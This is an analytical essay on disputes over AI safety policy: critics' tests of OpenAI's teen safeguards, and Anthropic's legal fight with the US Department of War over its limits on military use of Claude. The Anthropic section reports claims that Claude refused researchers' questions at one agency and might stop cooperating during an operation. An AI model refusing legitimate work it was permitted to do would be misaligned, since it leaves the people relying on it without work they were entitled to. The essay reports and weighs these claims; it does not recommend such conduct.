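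The institute that ran the tests also gets part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, and KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from several companies whose products it evaluates. This funding makes a harsh verdict somewhat more credible, as it does with other paid testers. But an organisation that campaigns for stricter rules benefits from alarming results. Common Sense Media doesn't seem to single out OpenAI, since it also judged Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers' mental health support (Common Sense Media, 2025). The best reason to take its findings seriously is that it described the tests in enough detail for OpenAI or anyone else to repeat them.

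### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, was about whether a company may limit how the military uses its model. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and the negotiations failed.

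In March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The designations allowed the Department of War to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an active operation. As evidence, the department reported that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use.

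Anthropic challenged both designations and got opposite results. On 27 August, a federal court in California struck down the first because the law behind it concerns the risk of sabotage by an "adversary". The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind this designation covers risks from "any person", and the majority decided that it doesn't require hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought it did. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The two courts worked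 from the same facts but interpreted the department's motives differently.

Lawyers outside the case have criticised the appeals ruling or warned about its reach. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had resolved Claude's refusals by then, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its version of Claude after deployment. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use a law traditionally associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions get in its way. By 13 November, Anthropic had challenged the ruling, but the second designation was still in force.

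Neither the appeals court nor the California court decided whether Anthropic's two limits are wise. The appeals court considered only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Citing either ruling as evidence for or against Claude's fitness to control weapons would therefore be misleading.

### Which experts could help

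OpenAI and Anthropic would need different experts to answer their critics. OpenAI's critics doubted that its safeguards worked, so it needs people who can measure how well they work. Psychiatrists can decide which messages should lead to an alert, and independent engineers can check the system's records for whether it sent one. A law professor could defend OpenAI's right to offer a teen version, but few of these critics had questioned that right.

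Similar measurements could help Anthropic only up to a point, depending on why it opposes autonomous weapons. If the reason is that Claude makes too many mistakes, weapons engineers can measure them, and a better model might remove the objection. But the error rate is irrelevant if Anthropic believes that no machine should decide to kill a person. Critics should therefore ask for a company's reasons as well as its rule.

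Other specialists could clarify parts of the dispute. Military commanders can describe what happens when a system stops following instructions during an operation. Scholars of surveillance can explain how much a government could lawfully learn about its citizens by using AI to combine records. Lawyers can say which restrictions a supplier may put in a contract. After hearing all of them, reasonable people could still disagree about whether an elected government or a private supplier should decide how the military uses AI.

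The government's best argument is that its officials answer to voters, and that no voter gave a supplier the power to block lawful operations. Anthropic can reply that companies ordinarily choose what they sell and on what terms, and that the department can buy from someone else. That reply would be weaker if no other company could supply a comparable model. But the government's designation goes further than switching suppliers, because it restricts what other companies may use in their defence work.

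### Limits on openness

A company sometimes has good reason to refuse a critic's request. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to publish what triggers an alert, for example, but a teenager who knew the exact triggers could avoid them. OpenAI could publish the share of test cases that lead to an alert, and the typical delay, without revealing the triggers.

Privacy also limits disclosure. OpenAI can't publish real conversations about suicide to show that its alerts work, and it restricts what it tells parents. Outside tests are useful partly because they can use invented conversations, which avoid most of this problem.

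Lawsuits also discourage companies from admitting faults. Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October over alleged harm to children, according to Safe on Social's *What ChatGPT for Teens Should Teach Us This Digital Citizenship Week* (2026), an opinion piece issued as a press release. If OpenAI published a high rate of missed alerts, the states' lawyers would probably quote it. But a company can't expect parents to treat its silence as evidence of safety. It could agree in advance on a test with an independent body and let that body publish the results, good or bad.

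Both companies also got into trouble partly because they had been open. OpenAI's published rules for under-18s gave Common Sense Media a standard to test ChatGPT against. Anthropic's statement that an operation would violate its terms became part of the government's evidence. If critics only punish such openness, companies will learn to write vaguer rules. Common Sense Media credited OpenAI for publishing more about the launch than many companies do. Critics lose nothing by giving such credit, and it makes the next disclosure a little easier.

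### The cost of changing course

A company that reverses a position can lose money and credibility, and the new position may have its own faults. If OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to adults, teenagers would lose a tutor many of them use, and some would register as adults. In Common Sense Media's own test, nothing moved such users to the protected version. A ban without better age checks could therefore leave some teenagers with fewer protections than they have now.

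Anthropic may lose defence work for years if it keeps its two limits. Dropping them might recover its military business, but every large customer would learn that enough pressure can remove a safety rule.

A company can reverse a policy more easily if it has said in advance what would change its mind. Suppose OpenAI had announced in August that it would suspend the alerts, and tell parents not to rely on them, if they missed more than 5 percent of clear disclosures in an independent test. Suspending them after a bad result would then have kept a promise. Without such a commitment, the same decision looks like an admission of failure, and the company has a reason to attack the test instead. A promise made before anyone has checked whether it is wise makes it harder to change course, as Altman's early announcement of adult mode did.

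### "Some bad things"

In October 2026, Sam Altman told Politico how OpenAI's approach to strict safeguards differs from Anthropic's. Austin quotes him arguing for tolerating "some bad things" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to decide for themselves.

The remark is hard to reject when stated so generally, since almost every country accepts some road deaths in exchange for cars. But it leaves out how many bad things happen, which ones, and to whom. Experts can help supply these details. Psychiatrists and statisticians might estimate how many vulnerable users a chatbot harms, and education researchers might estimate how much students learn from it.

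Those estimates would still leave open how many students' better grades are worth one teenager's medical emergency. Adding up the benefits and harms also hides that they often fall on different people. The teenager may have gained nothing from the other students' success and may never have agreed to the risk.

Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make this choice. The US government could say the same about Anthropic's leaders, who decided which lawful military uses were unacceptable. Anyone who raises the objection against only one company needs to explain why it doesn't apply to the other. One possible explanation is that Anthropic refused to take part in something, whereas OpenAI exposes people to a risk. That difference matters, but a refusal can also harm people if the department is right about what happens when a system stops cooperating in combat.

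People also disagree about what agency means. Torney told Engadget that OpenAI had defended a "Show me the answer" button in Study Mode partly as a way to give young users agency. He replied that parents would fire a private tutor who offered to do their child's homework. Researchers can measure how the button affects learning, but that won't settle how much a 13-year-old's wish to skip the lesson should count.
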